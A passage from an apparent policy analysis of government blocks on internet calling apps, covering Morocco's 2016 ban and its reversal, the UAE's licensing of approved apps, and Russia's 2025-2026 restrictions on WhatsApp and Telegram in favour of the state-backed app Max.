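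The multiplier has a similar problem. It comes from a 2009 study which found that each American internet job supported about 1.54 jobs elsewhere, but blocking calls doesn't necessarily remove any jobs. A family in Casablanca that can no longer call Brussels for free is worse off, even if nobody's job depended on the call.

Other choices could make the figure too low. A fuller version of *The Attention Economy* estimates the yearly gain from free services at 0.74 per cent of GDP for 2007 to 2011, which would raise Morocco's total to about $1.03 billion. West calls the estimate conservative because it omits lost tax, productivity and business confidence. Some of those losses probably occurred, since entrepreneurs complained that start-ups relied on these apps to talk to clients abroad.

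The 182 days run only from 1 January to 30 June, when the study period ended, but the press reported the sum as the cost of the whole ban. Extending the period to 23 October raises the estimate to about $523 million. Changing one input can make the result $32 million or $1 billion, and none of these figures is based on a measurement of anything that happened in Morocco.

### Why the calls came back

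On 24 October, Moroccans discovered by trial and error that calls were working again. *Morocco's VoIP Ban Quietly Reversed Without Official Announcement* (Kessio, 2016) advised readers to keep their VPNs because ANRT had announced nothing and calls worked inconsistently. Several events that may have caused the reversal happened within a few weeks of each other.

| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
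| 26 September | ANRT issues a warning to Maroc Telecom for not opening its lines to competitors |
| 6 October | Brookings publishes its report |
| 18 October | Date set for the court hearing in Rabat |
| 19 October | Moroccan press reports the $320 million figure |
| 20 October | The official bulletin publishes the warning to Maroc Telecom |
| 24 October | Calls work again |
| 25 October | ANRT's head loses the post |
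| 3 November | ANRT orders the operators to restore calls fully |
| 4 November | ANRT announces the end of the ban |
| 7 November | The UN climate conference opens in Marrakesh |

In its announcement, ANRT cited its evaluation of the national and international markets, the legal context and the need to develop a sector "that benefits customers". These reasons could justify lifting the ban at almost any time.

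*Morocco reverses app ban after internet shutdowns report* (Brookings, 2016) linked the reversal to Brookings' own report, while acknowledging that ANRT had given no reason. The report came out 18 days before the reversal, and *Morocco Loses $320 Million due to VoIP Blockage* (Igrouane, 2016) brought its estimate of the losses to Moroccan readers five days before calls returned. The report may have added to the pressure, since an embarrassing number can matter to officials even when the method behind it is poor. But the timing fits most of the other explanations equally well, and no official seems to have cited the report as a reason.

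ANRT's head, Azzedine El Mountassir Billah, was dismissed a day after calls returned, so his dismissal cannot have caused the first restoration, though it may have made the formal one easier. Informed sources said that auditors had found breaches of good management. Much of the Moroccan press instead suspected that the reason was the dispute with Maroc Telecom over access to its lines, according to a summary on a local blog, The View From Fez's *Telco Turmoil as CEO is Fired* (2016). If the press was right, the dismissal was a victory for Maroc Telecom and is unlikely to have led to the end of a ban that protected the company's revenue. The dispute continued, and in January 2020 ANRT fined Maroc Telecom 3.3 billion dirhams, about $340 million, for failing to provide that access (Norton Rose Fulbright's *First enforcement decision under Moroccan competition regime* (2020)).

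Public anger had been strongest in January, and the ban outlasted it by many months. The October issue of Clifford Chance's newsletter reports that ANRT extended the block in September to Google Duo, an app built on different calling technology from the others. This also counts against Psiphon's view that evasion had made the block pointless. Protest did, however, make the ban an issue in that autumn's legislative elections, when several parties, including the one that finished second, promised to end it.

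The UN climate conference best explains when Morocco lifted the ban. Thousands of foreign officials and journalists were about to arrive, and WhatsApp calls would not have worked on their phones. Users quoted in Global Voices' *Morocco Unblocks VoIP Applications Ahead of UN Climate Conference* (2016) assumed this was the reason and expected the ban to return once the visitors had left. It did not return, and Oxford Business Group, writing at least a year later, treats it as over. The conference does not explain why the ban stayed lifted, but ANRT had announced its end publicly and would have had to reopen the dispute to bring it back.

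The operators also had less reason to ask for the block to be restored as they sold more data. On the day calls returned, TeleGeography reported results in which Maroc Telecom's chairman stressed the strong growth in customers' data use (SAMENA Council (2016)). The calls themselves bring in little money because they use little data. At the rate Baset and Schulzrinne measured for Skype, a gigabyte lasts for about 69 hours of conversation. But people buy data plans partly for the apps, and a plan is worth less to them if the apps cannot make calls.

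## United Arab Emirates: licensed calling apps since 2006

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) issued its first policy on internet calls on 26 December 2006 and still reserves them for licensed companies and approved apps. Morocco's block on calling apps, by comparison, lasted about ten months. UAE residents can legally call their families on Zoom, but not on WhatsApp. The government has allowed more services several times, but each one still needs permission.

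### Two companies with the right to carry calls

The Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (TRA), now the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), replaced its 2006 policy with *Regulatory Policy Voice Over Internet Protocol* (2009) on 30 December 2009. The policy defines VoIP as any service that carries voice by the Internet Protocol, so it covers free calls between two apps, which India and China allowed. Anyone providing such a service in the country needed a licence. Only Etisalat and du held one, and the TRA did not intend to license any other company for VoIP. Etisalat, the incumbent, traded as e& from 2022 until it took back its old name in October 2026, according to Developing Telecoms' *Goodbye e&; welcome back etisalat*.

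The TRA gave competition as its reason. It argued that unregulated internet calls might help consumers in the short term but would hold back "sustainable and meaningful competition" if they came "at too early a stage". It was presumably worried about du, whose licence dated only from 2006. A new company that has to build a network needs income from calls, and if free apps took that income first, Etisalat might have been left without a serious rival. Du's chief executive, Osman Sultan, later defended the restriction as protecting the operators' investments, according to TelecomTalk's *After Etisalat Du blocks Free Voice Call Feature of WhatsApp in UAE*.

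That was a reasonable case for a delay, but it is hard to make twenty years later. MEA Tech Watch's *UAE renews e& and du telecom licences through 2046* (2026) reports that fibre-to-the-home penetration has reached 99.7 per cent, the highest in the world. In August 2026 the TDRA renewed both companies' licences for another 20 years.

The 2006 policy was even stricter. It let Etisalat and du use internet technology to carry their ordinary international calls, but not sell international VoIP as a service. The 2009 policy let them sell it, and also exempted "closed groups", such as the offices of one company or a university's research network, as long as nobody could use the group's network to talk to people on the public network.

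According to the regulator's answers to common questions, published by Emirates 24/7 in March 2010, Skype calls were illegal unless Skype obtained a licence or worked with an operator, and people who used unlicensed calling software were legally liable. The regulator said partnerships were a commercial decision for the operators and set no deadline for them to offer their own VoIP services. Since it did not plan to issue more licences, Etisalat and du could in practice decide whether a competitor entered their market. Rouzbeh Pasha, a Skype executive, called the new policy a small step and said there was no reason to treat domestic and international internet calls differently.

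### From a right to block to a duty to block

Under the 2009 policy, an operator was "entitled to block" an unlicensed service on its network unless the TRA told it not to. In 2010 the TRA stressed that it did not block calls itself, but it already required operators to block the websites of unlicensed calling services.

The TDRA's *Internet Access Management* (2017), the general policy on blocking, obliges operators to block all prohibited content, and its definition of content includes applications and protocols. One of the prohibited categories is "illegal communication services", according to the UAE government's *Media regulation* page. For a calling app, the policy works roughly as follows:

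1. Systems on the operator's network look for prohibited content. The public and government bodies can also report it.
2. The operator identifies the content by its web address, its pattern or its "digital footprint". Picking out the calls in a messaging app takes deep packet inspection.
3. The operator blocks the content for all its customers and tries not to affect anything else. If it cannot avoid that, it asks the TDRA, which weighs the importance of what would be lost.
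4. The operator shows the user a message explaining the block, if it is technically able to. This is easy on a website, but a blocked call in an app may simply fail to connect.

An organisation can apply for an exemption for a particular internet line by giving a reason and listing its users. Only the TDRA can approve the request. The operators pay for the blocking systems and for the TDRA's means of checking them. Etisalat and du can presumably afford this, since the same systems keep free competitors off their networks.

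### What residents can use, and what it costs

Etisalat blocked WhatsApp's calling feature within a week of its launch in the country, TelecomTalk reported. Around New Year 2018, customers complained on Twitter that they could not use Skype. Etisalat replied that Skype was unlicensed and therefore prohibited content, according to Arabian Business. Within days, the operators began selling paid plans for other calling apps, according to the consultancy Analysys Mason (2018).

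The plans covered two apps, BOTIM and C'Me. Both operators charged 50 dirhams a month (about $14) for calls on a mobile phone and 100 dirhams (about $27) for calls over home Wi-Fi, according to Cherrayil's *No issue with licensed VoIP services in UAE*. A worker with a mobile plan paid 600 dirhams a year to use apps whose equivalents were free in most countries. The worker's relatives had to install the same app to receive the calls.

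Majed Sultan Al Mesmar, then the regulator's deputy head, told Cherrayil that BOTIM and C'Me had applied through the operators and that no other company had approached the regulator. But that April, Microsoft had said it was in talks with the regulator about Skype. Both statements can be true if Microsoft never applied.

By late 2019 people could also use the licensed apps HiU, Yzer and Voico, according to Gulf Business. In 2022 Etisalat launched GoChat Messenger, which Tabrez's *All the voice, video calling apps you can use in the UAE* describes as free. *Stay connected with internet calling apps in the UAE*, a guide from the property website Bayut, says residents need a calling plan from an operator to make unlimited calls. The price of a legal call may therefore depend on the app and the plan, and the 2018 prices may no longer apply.

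iPhones sold in the UAE usually come without FaceTime, Apple's calling program, according to *Long-banned FaceTime calls apparently working in UAE* (2021), an Associated Press report in Arab News. A VPN that hides calls from the network cannot restore the missing program. Phones bought abroad do have FaceTime, so the operators also need to block it on the network.

The regulator publishes a list of permitted apps. Khaleej Times reproduced a version with 17 apps, while Tabrez's Gulf News article, still online in June 2026, lists 15.

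| Service | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| BOTIM, GoChat Messenger, Voico, Comera | Permitted; some may need a paid plan |
| Microsoft Teams, Zoom, Google Meet, Cisco Webex, Slack | Permitted; several have a free version |
| Etisalat's CloudTalk Meeting | Permitted, from 60 dirhams a month |
| WhatsApp and FaceTime calls | Not on the list |

The TDRA does not seem to have announced any change since June. The list is good evidence of which services are legal, but weaker evidence that calls on every other service fail. In June 2017, people in several parts of the country found that they could make WhatsApp calls even though the app did not have permission, and the regulator responded that "there is no change" in its policy, according to Gulf Business' *WhatsApp calls not blocked in the UAE, but VoIP remains illegal*.

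### Why the exceptions did not end the rule

In March 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools, the regulators of the UAE and Oman permitted some apps for remote work and study, including Zoom and Skype for Business, but not WhatsApp or the ordinary version of Skype. Analysys Mason's *COVID-19* advised the UAE's operators to prepare for a gradual end to the ban, because the public would want to keep the new apps and add others. That forecast was partly right, since Teams and Zoom are still on the list of permitted apps, but more than six years later WhatsApp is not.

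The restrictions next eased around Expo 2020, a world fair that Dubai held a year late. On 30 September 2021, people at the site could make WhatsApp calls, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp calls working on the Expo 2020 Dubai site*. Some people elsewhere could too, and reporters at Khaleej Times made a WhatsApp call with clear sound. On 10 October, FaceTime also seemed to be working. The regulator announced nothing and did not answer the Associated Press's questions.

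Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, a senior cyber security official, told the broadcaster CNBC in 2019 that the ban on WhatsApp calls could end soon. *United Arab Emirates*, a report by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political and internet freedom, says he announced in December 2020 that the government was discussing ending the ban. WhatsApp calls and FaceTime remained blocked.

These exceptions probably helped the rule survive, because they covered the people best placed to complain about it. Companies got closed networks in 2009, and an analyst told Cherrayil that large ones used their own VPNs to reach Skype. After March 2020, any employer could hold video meetings with clients abroad. Visitors to the Expo could call home. A ban that stopped all these calls would have turned businesses, universities and the tourism industry against the regulator.

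The burden still fell mostly on the many residents with families abroad. Foreigners made up about 90 per cent of Dubai's 3.19 million residents, according to Oxford Business Group's *The path of VOIP liberalisation in Dubai*, which described considerable pressure to relax the policy. But foreigners have no vote, and even citizens elect only part of an advisory body, the Federal National Council. When a council member asked why the UAE prohibited services that many other countries allowed, the head of the regulator replied that the services needed the operators' approval and that there were no plans to unblock them, according to Khaleej Times' *Free calling apps to remain blocked in UAE*.

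The exceptions also helped residents. Tabrez presents the permitted apps as ways to catch up with family and friends, and the free version of Zoom allows meetings of up to 40 minutes. A resident who doesn't want to pay for BOTIM can send a Zoom link to a sister in Manila. This is less convenient than calling her on WhatsApp, where she already has an account, but it makes the ban easier to live with.

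### The law on VPNs

The UAE does not ban VPNs, but Article 10 of its 2021 cybercrime law punishes anyone who disguises an internet address, by using someone else's or by any other means, "with the intent to commit an offence" or to prevent its discovery. The penalty is "temporary imprisonment" (a fixed term, not life), a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $545,000), or both. Gulf News reported this wording from a Public Prosecution warning in March 2022. A 2016 amendment, which Dawn quoted, had already set the same fines in almost the same words. Mondaq's *Combating Rumors and Cybercrimes* describes a 2024 amendment to a different article, on websites for terrorist and other illicit groups.

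An employee who connects to the office through a VPN commits no offence under Article 10, because the employee isn't using it to commit or hide a crime. The law is less clear on WhatsApp calls made through a VPN. The TDRA warns that anyone who uses internet calls illegally "may be committing a criminal offence", according to Khaleej Times. If the call is an offence, using a VPN to make it seems to fall under Article 10. Gulf News' *Is VoIP (internet call) legal in the UAE?* similarly says that VPNs are legal on conditions that include following the rules on VoIP.

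The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE leads the world in VPN use* goes further and describes any use of a VPN to reach blocked sites or apps as punishable. The authorities may interpret the law that way, but its text requires an intended or hidden offence. It is unclear how often, if ever, prosecutors have charged someone who only wanted to phone home. The minimum fine would pay for a 50-dirham monthly calling plan for more than 800 years, so it could still deter people.

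The blocking policy prohibits technologies "exclusively designed and used" to reach prohibited content, and only the TDRA can decide which technologies qualify. An ordinary VPN protocol has too many lawful uses to fit that description.

### How many people get around the block, and what it earns

People in the UAE downloaded VPN apps more than 6 million times in 2025, the highest rate in the world, according to Cybernews figures that The Global Filipino Magazine reported. That is roughly one download for every two of the country's about 11.4 million residents. The count can overstate the number of users, because one person may try several apps or reinstall the same one, but it also leaves out VPNs that employers supply and apps that people installed in earlier years.

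The magazine cites experts who attribute the Gulf's high figures to restrictions on internet calls. The comparison with neighbouring countries supports this only in part:

| Country | VPN downloads in 2025 | Calling apps in January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Over 6 million, or about 52% of the population | Mostly blocked |
| Qatar | 39.6% | Allowed |
| Oman | 36.7% | Blocked |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.7% | Some allowed |

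The percentages seem to be downloads relative to population, and the last column follows Analysys Mason. Qatar allowed calling apps, yet its figure is slightly higher than Oman's, so many people in the region evidently want VPNs for other reasons, such as reaching blocked websites or privacy. If the figures for Saudi Arabia and Qatar show roughly what demand would be without a block on calls, the block might account for 12 to 32 downloads per 100 residents in the UAE. This is a very rough guess, and it doesn't measure how many calls people made.

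The income from the restriction is even harder to estimate. Analysys Mason found that operators across the Middle East blocked calling apps to protect their voice revenue, especially from international calls. There seems to be no public figure for how much Etisalat and du earn from the calls and plans that the block protects. If a million people bought the mobile plan at 50 dirhams a month (an invented number), it would bring in 600 million dirhams a year, or about $163 million, before the app companies took any share. The operators would also earn money from people who made ordinary international calls because the free apps did not work.

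VPN use need not reduce this income much. Operators lose nothing when a resident who would never have bought a plan uses a VPN instead, and they still sell that resident data.

### Saudi Arabia and Oman

Saudi Arabia lifted its block in September 2017. The communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, ordered operators to unblock calling apps that met regulatory requirements, and FaceTime, Skype, Telegram and several others became available, according to Arab News. A Sri Lankan accountant told the newspaper that he had been able to talk to his relatives at home, and that many people like him had been spending a lot on calls. Analysys Mason dates the change to November and says it covered only some apps, so it may have happened in stages.

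Saudi Arabia also set conditions for approval, but the apps it approved included the free global services people already used. In the UAE, companies had to go through an operator that sold competing calls, and the operators could charge for the first two apps approved.

Oman stayed closer to the Emirati model. The operator Ooredoo launched its own calling app there in July 2016 while outside services remained blocked. The Omani TRA's *Authorization to Provide Voice or Video Telecommunications Services through the Internet Protocol* sets out how a company can apply to offer such a service. The company pays 1,000 rials to apply and 8,000 for a five-year authorisation, about $23,400 in all. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could easily afford that. If WhatsApp calls are still unavailable in Oman, the reason must be something other than the fee, perhaps the conditions attached to the authorisation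 or a refusal to grant it.

### Why the restriction has lasted

The UAE's government has a financial reason to protect the two operators, since state funds hold large stakes in both. But the Saudi state owned most of its largest operator and opened the market anyway. Morocco's government also had a large share in the incumbent. State ownership can explain why a government starts blocking internet calls, but it does not predict which governments will stop.

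The policy was practical because Etisalat and du controlled access to the internet. For most of the period they supplied every ordinary connection, so customers who disliked the block could not switch to a provider without it. The regulator has since given the satellite company Starlink a ten-year licence to sell internet access, according to Tanner, in *Starlink gets ten-year licence to operate in the UAE*. This need not weaken the block, because Starlink is subject to the country's regulatory and technical rules, and the blocking policy applies to every licensed internet provider. However, Morocco's three operators had the same kind of control in 2016, and their block ended within the year.

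The interest in interception is harder to judge because the government has said little about it. The 2009 policy requires licensed VoIP companies to meet all the state's national security and crime-prevention requirements. The law firm DLA Piper reports that the regulator objected to apps that did not allow lawful interception. The list of permitted apps fits this explanation fairly well. WhatsApp and FaceTime encrypt calls end-to-end, so neither company can listen to them, while companies such as Zoom and Microsoft by default hold the keys to calls on their services. Residents can also call home on Zoom for free, which would be odd if revenue were the government's only concern.

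Revenue could still explain the difference. Far more people have WhatsApp than would arrange a family call on Zoom, so allowing WhatsApp calls would cost the operators much more. The main motive may also have changed. In 2009 the regulator wrote mainly about competition, and Skype's offence was selling calls without a licence. Since 2020 the government has accepted free calls on several foreign services, which suggests that access to the calls now matters more relative to revenue.

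Legal substitutes were probably the main reason the policy lasted. Morocco's operators blocked internet calls that people relied on and offered only ordinary paid calls instead, whereas the UAE and Oman had licensed apps. These two governments may also have licensed apps because they already intended to keep their blocks. Either way, Emirati officials could answer complaints by pointing to a list of apps that worked.

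No independent body could overrule the policy either. Freedom House's 2025 report gives the UAE's regulators 0 out of 4 for independence, and political parties are banned, so the issue could not decide an election as it did in Morocco. Saudi Arabia lifted its block by ministerial order, without such an election. The UAE's government could likewise allow WhatsApp calls whenever it decided they were worth more to it than the block.

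## Russia: blocking calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, 2025 to 2026

Russians could make free calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, the country's two most popular messaging apps, until August 2025, when the government began degrading the calls while letting messages through. By April 2026 it was blocking both apps outright and pushing people towards Max, a Russian app whose messages the security services can obtain. The UAE had restricted internet calls before most residents owned a smartphone, but Russia took away services that more than 90 million people were already using.

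### From bad calls to blocked apps

Mediazona's *No country for calls* (2025) reports that in October 2024 Andrey Lipov, the head of the communications regulator Roskomnadzor, warned messaging companies that until they complied, "no one will be able to make calls through you". The Moscow Times' *Suspected Government Tests Disrupt WhatsApp and Telegram Calls in Russia* (2025) cites an anonymous industry source who said that tests of selective call blocking began on 1 August 2025. On 10 August people across the country complained that they could not hold a conversation on WhatsApp or Telegram. Three days later Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was "partially" limiting calls to fight fraud, and said it was introducing no other restrictions.

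Russia added more restrictions that autumn. In December it blocked FaceTime and warned that it might block WhatsApp completely. On 10 February 2026 it confirmed that it was slowing down all of Telegram. Two days later, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that Russia was blocking WhatsApp, according to The Moscow Times' *WhatsApp Accuses Russian Government of Trying to ‘Fully Block’ Platform*. WhatsApp's website had also disappeared from Russia's national domain name system.

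Telegram remained accessible a little longer. In *Russia blocked Telegram*, Xynou (2026) examined tests that volunteers on 547 Russian networks ran on their own connections for the OONI project. Signs of blocking jumped on 20 March and stayed high, most clearly on the networks of large operators such as Rostelecom and MTS, though some networks showed no block. By the morning of 10 April, 95 per cent of the tests showed anomalies, according to Meduza's *Telegram blocking rate in Russia reaches 95%* (2026). That is a share of tests, not of users, and volunteers test some networks more than others.

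Both apps were still restricted at the end of November 2026. *Какие популярные сайты, социальные сети и сервисы заблокированы в России*, an overview published on the Russian site SecurityLab on 25 November, lists WhatsApp as blocked, along with Signal, Viber, Discord and FaceTime. It describes large-scale restrictions on Telegram, with some operators blocking its connections. Kazakov (2026), in *Контакты России с мессенджером Telegram продолжаются, заявили в Кремле*, reports that Peskov said in July that contacts with Telegram about restoring access were continuing, though the company was not very active in them. That same week in July, news broke that the FSB, the security service, had charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in absentia with assisting terrorism. On 4 December, ComNews' *В России долги Telegram по штрафам превысили 59 млн руб* (2026) put the company's overdue Russian fines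 at more than 59 million roubles, or about $710,000.

### What had changed since 2018

Russia had tried to block Telegram before and failed. A 2016 law required internet companies to hand over their encryption keys, and in 2018 Roskomnadzor obtained a court order against Telegram under that law. It then tried to block the app by internet address, which works badly when an app keeps changing addresses and can cut off other businesses that use the same hosting company. In 2020 Roskomnadzor lifted the ban, saying that Durov had agreed to help fight terrorism and extremism. Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026) reports that many people took this as an admission that Roskomnadzor could not enforce the order.

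By 2025 the operators' lines had filtering machines that the state supplies and controls. The law has required every internet provider to install them since 2019, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). The machines, known by the Russian initials TSPU, for "technical means of countering threats", use deep packet inspection instead of relying on lists of addresses. Operators in Morocco and the UAE did the blocking themselves, so they had some say in how thorough it was, but Russian providers have little choice, even if they would rather not annoy their customers.

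Roskomnadzor has not published its method for spoiling calls, but it probably works something like this:

1. Someone in Kazan calls a friend on WhatsApp. The app sends the request in the same way as a text message, the TSPU machine lets it through, and the friend's phone rings.
2. When the friend answers, the two phones start exchanging speech, and the machine recognises the stream even though it is encrypted.
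3. The machine throws away some of the packets or holds them back.
4. The voices break up, but text messages sent at the same time still arrive.

This fits what users described in August 2025, when calls connected but were too choppy for conversation. It also gave Roskomnadzor a milder first step than it had in 2018. Users kept their chats and contacts, and those with a bad line might have blamed the weather or the operator until the regulator explained the cause.

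The system still has gaps, and the uneven OONI results suggest that the machines do not work the same way on every network. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), by OSW, a state research institute in Warsaw, reports that small and medium-sized companies hold about 30 per cent of the fixed broadband market and that the government has been planning licence rules that could push many of them out. OSW expects this to leave five large companies under state control. That would make the filtering easier to run and probably make internet access more expensive.

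### Max

VK, a Russian internet company whose owners have close ties to the government, created the messaging app Max in March 2025. In July the government made it the "national multifunctional messenger", meant to combine chats and calls with state services and digital documents. From September, manufacturers had to install Max on every new phone and tablet sold in Russia. Schools and universities had to move their group chats to it, and housing associations faced heavy fines if they did not. Some people could not log in to the state services website without it.

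In *Why Russia Can't Quite Let Go of WhatsApp*, the Russian internet freedom activist Darbinyan (2026) says the main objection to Max is that Russian law requires it to store its users' messages and recordings and hand them over to the authorities. Darbinyan adds that Max did not seem to be spying on anything beyond what people typed or said in it. Experts later reported that Max contacted WhatsApp and Telegram domains and might be checking whether the phone was using a VPN, which Max denied.

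Max still grew quickly. It had 70 million monthly users in December 2025 and 77.5 million in February. In July, Vedomosti's *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026) reported that Max had overtaken Telegram to become the country's largest messenger by monthly reach. This counts against OSW's judgement in April, at least as a claim about user numbers, that Max had failed to become popular because many of the 107 million people who had registered limited their use of it.

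It is harder to tell how willingly people use Max. A mother who opens it every morning to read the class chat counts as a daily user even if she uses other apps for everything else. Some people bought a cheap second phone just for Max, and Darbinyan reports that these phones are now common enough to have a name, "Maxphones". Max was still new when the Russian government began disrupting calls on rival apps, whereas China's domestic apps had won most of their users before Skype left the app stores.

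In July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on Max, a decision Peskov called absurd, according to RT's *Песков назвал абсурдным введение санкций против мессенджера MAX* (2026). That summer Apple and Google removed VK's apps, including Max, from their stores. VK's apps lost a total of 1.35 million active users in July, by one estimate in Kommersant's *Пользователи на удаленке* (2026), though VK attributed the loss to the season. Removal should hurt Max less than an ordinary app, because Max comes preinstalled on new phones and Android users can install apps from elsewhere.

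Some Russians turned to other foreign messaging apps. In March, Turkey's BiP, South Korea's KakaoTalk and China's WeChat had about 3.3 million Russian users between them, 60 per cent more than before. By late July BiP and KakaoTalk were failing too, according to Internetua's *У Росії блокують месенджери, що стали альтернативою Telegram* (2026). The report comes from a Ukrainian government centre, which is not a neutral source, and the Russian authorities gave no explanation for the failures.

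### Four ways to count users

Published figures for WhatsApp and Telegram seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | WhatsApp | Telegram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Budget | People who used the Android app at least once in the month | September 2025 to September 2026 | 82 million to 57.9 million | 91 million to 114 million |
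| Rodnaya Rech | People reached in a day | January to May 2026 | Down 43% to 25.6 million | Down 49.3% to 40.2 million |
| Mediascope | Average daily users aged 12 and over | April to August 2026 | Down 24% to 22.6 million | Down 33% to 33.8 million |
| CloudBuying | Monthly users | One year to summer 2026 | Not given | 90.8 million to 75.7 million |

The first and third rows come from SecurityLab's *Мыши плакали, кололись, но скачали обходы* (2026). The steep falls in the second row are in daily use and come from Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026). Someone who used to open WhatsApp every day and now opens it once a week through a VPN appears in the daily count only one day a week, but still appears in every monthly count. So WhatsApp could lose nearly half its daily audience in five months and less than a third of its monthly audience in a year.

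Telegram's monthly figures are harder to interpret. Digital Budget counted 114 million people in a country of roughly 145 million, even though it left out iPhones. CloudBuying's analysts told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, for *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026), that the monthly audience fell by 17 per cent over a similar period. Digital Budget's figure could be too high if its method counts some people with two phones twice, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. It is safer to say that Telegram kept a very large monthly audience than that the audience grew. The drop in daily use is better supported. CloudBuying also found a drop, with Telegram's daily reach falling from 55.3 to 28.7 per cent of people aged 12 and over, although several of these firms may be relying on the same data.

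The steepest falls in Digital Budget's series for WhatsApp came in January and February 2026, when the audience shrank by 13 and then 10 per cent. It grew again in July and August and fell by half a per cent in September. Those changes imply a low of about 54.8 million in June, so WhatsApp had regained about 3 million of the 27 million users it had lost. Igor Demidov, the head of a digital agency, thinks people had learned to get around the block and gone back to their old contacts. The removal of Max from the app stores may have helped WhatsApp recover, but nobody has shown that it did.

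Degrading calls on WhatsApp and Telegram barely changed how many people used either app. Darbinyan reports that WhatsApp had 82.07 million users in August 2025 and 81.24 million in October, while Telegram gained 127,700. Bad calls alone did not drive people to Max, though the government may have hoped they would. People kept using the two apps for messages, and many left only when messaging became difficult too.

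### VPNs and the price of fighting them

In March 2026, people in Russia downloaded the five most popular VPN apps 9.2 million times from Google's store, 14 times as many as in March 2025. *Two phones and an app* (Osborn, 2026), a Reuters report, cites this figure from Kommersant, which got it from Digital Budget. Downloads exaggerate the number of new users, because Roskomnadzor keeps blocking VPNs and users have to keep replacing them. Roskomnadzor had blocked 469 VPNs by February, and since December it had also been blocking the three most popular VPN protocols. OSW nevertheless estimates that at least 40 per cent of Russians use a VPN.

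Using a VPN is legal in Russia, but in April the authorities tried to make it inconvenient. On government instructions, more than 20 websites, including the state services portal, the largest bank and the main online shops, began turning away visitors who had a VPN switched on. The digital ministry also wanted operators to charge heavy VPN users more. An interior designer in Moscow told Osborn that she turns her VPN on to chat with friends abroad on WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a railway ticket, and uses a second phone to read clients' messages on Max. "You get used to it," she said, but less patient people may stop calling their friends abroad.

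The rule is a clever way around businesses' own need for VPNs, because a bank or shop can refuse VPN visitors without affecting anyone's office network. But shops lose visitors. Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, lost 10 per cent of its traffic in the month the rule began, though other causes may have contributed.

The authorities also shut down mobile internet during security alerts, allowing only a "whitelist" of approved services, such as taxis and marketplaces. A VPN does not get around this, because its server is not on the list. In March an outage in Moscow lasted nearly three weeks. The government says the shutdowns stop Ukrainian drones from navigating by the mobile network, so they are not simply a measure against calling apps. But they show how much other activity a reliable block can disrupt.

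In a survey by the main employers' union, 85 per cent of companies described the effects of the internet restrictions on their business as "critical" or "significant", though companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Telegram channels that support the government also lost about 40 per cent of their views in the second half of March. Opposition channels lost only 17 per cent, apparently because their readers were more likely to have a VPN. Soldiers at the front lost a tool they used to communicate. According to CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026), advertisers were raising their Telegram budgets in June because the competition authority, which had declared such advertising illegal, had not started to fine anyone.

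Officials get around the restrictions too. Two sources close to the Kremlin told Osborn that loyal officials download VPNs and keep Max on a separate phone. One said some even remove that phone's microphone and camera. Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Vladimir Putin, posts regularly on X, which people in Russia can open only with a VPN.

In April Putin told lawmakers that it was "counterproductive" to "focus solely on bans and restrictions". His approval rating had just fallen from 75.1 per cent in February to 65.6 per cent, with a parliamentary election due in September. Rising prices, higher taxes and tiredness with the war had probably contributed to the fall as well. Osborn describes the remark as an instruction to act with more restraint, but in late June WhatsApp and Telegram still did not work without a VPN. In Morocco the parties had competed for votes by promising to restore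 calls. Russia's ruling party faced no such threat, and the Kremlin was worried about whether the vote would go smoothly, not about who would win.

### The case against scam calls

Roskomnadzor said in August 2025 that Telegram and WhatsApp had become the main voice services for defrauding people and recruiting saboteurs. The central bank's figures do not support the claim about fraud. In 2024, fraudsters reached 45.6 per cent of their victims by telephone call or text message and 15.7 per cent through messaging apps. If the block had stopped every scam on messaging apps, and no fraudster had switched to another method, it would have prevented about one case in six.

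The figures are for the year before the block, so fraudsters could have moved to the apps in the meantime. Roskomnadzor also had a fair complaint about lack of cooperation. Meta has granted no Russian requests for user data since 2019, although Russia never sent more than 56 in a year. Investigators can get records of ordinary telephone calls from Russian operators, but they cannot get records of WhatsApp calls from WhatsApp.

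There seem to be no public figures for the same categories after August 2025, so nobody outside the government can tell whether scams fell or moved to other channels. Darbinyan notes that fraud cases declined in 2025 but gives no monthly breakdown, and more than half of that year had passed before the block. Some fraudsters adapted and were soon using bought and stolen accounts on Max. Peskov himself had said that blocking foreign apps made little sense as an anti-fraud measure, since criminals use whatever tools are available.

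The mobile operators wanted the block for a different reason. MTS, Megafon, Beeline and Tele2 had reportedly lobbied for it, arguing that calls would return to their networks and help pay for maintenance under sanctions. Incumbents in Panama and Morocco had made the same basic argument, but Russia's operators made it in private and the government never adopted it in public.

Control over private conversation explains more of what followed than scam calls or revenue do. The authorities did not need to block text messages to stop scam calls, or push schools onto Max for the sake of revenue. Darbinyan goes further and argues that a foreign service's survival depends on whether Russia has a substitute for it, not on whether it obeys the law. He points out that Apple removed VPNs from its Russian store on request, yet Russia still blocked FaceTime. The example is weaker than it looks, because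 the authorities could plausibly say that Apple had stopped cooperating. Apple once answered up to 88 per cent of Russian requests for user data, but by 2023 it was granting almost none.

### Whether people stopped calling

The audience figures don't measure calls. People also use Telegram to read news and follow channels, and Digital Budget counts someone who opens it once a month to do that as an active user, even if they have not completed a call since August 2025. WhatsApp and Telegram presumably know how many calls their Russian users make, but neither seems to have published a number.

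The best indirect evidence comes from the ordinary telephone network. Open Systems' *Российские абоненты стали чаще звонить по телефону и отправлять СМС-сообщения* (2026) repeats figures that operators gave a Moscow news agency, comparing January to July 2026 with the same months of 2025. At MTS, calls per subscriber rose by a third and text messages doubled. Beeline's customers made twice as many calls early in the year. At a smaller operator, total talk time nearly doubled. Such large changes are unusual in a mature telephone market, and they suggest that the block was effective against a great many everyday calls.

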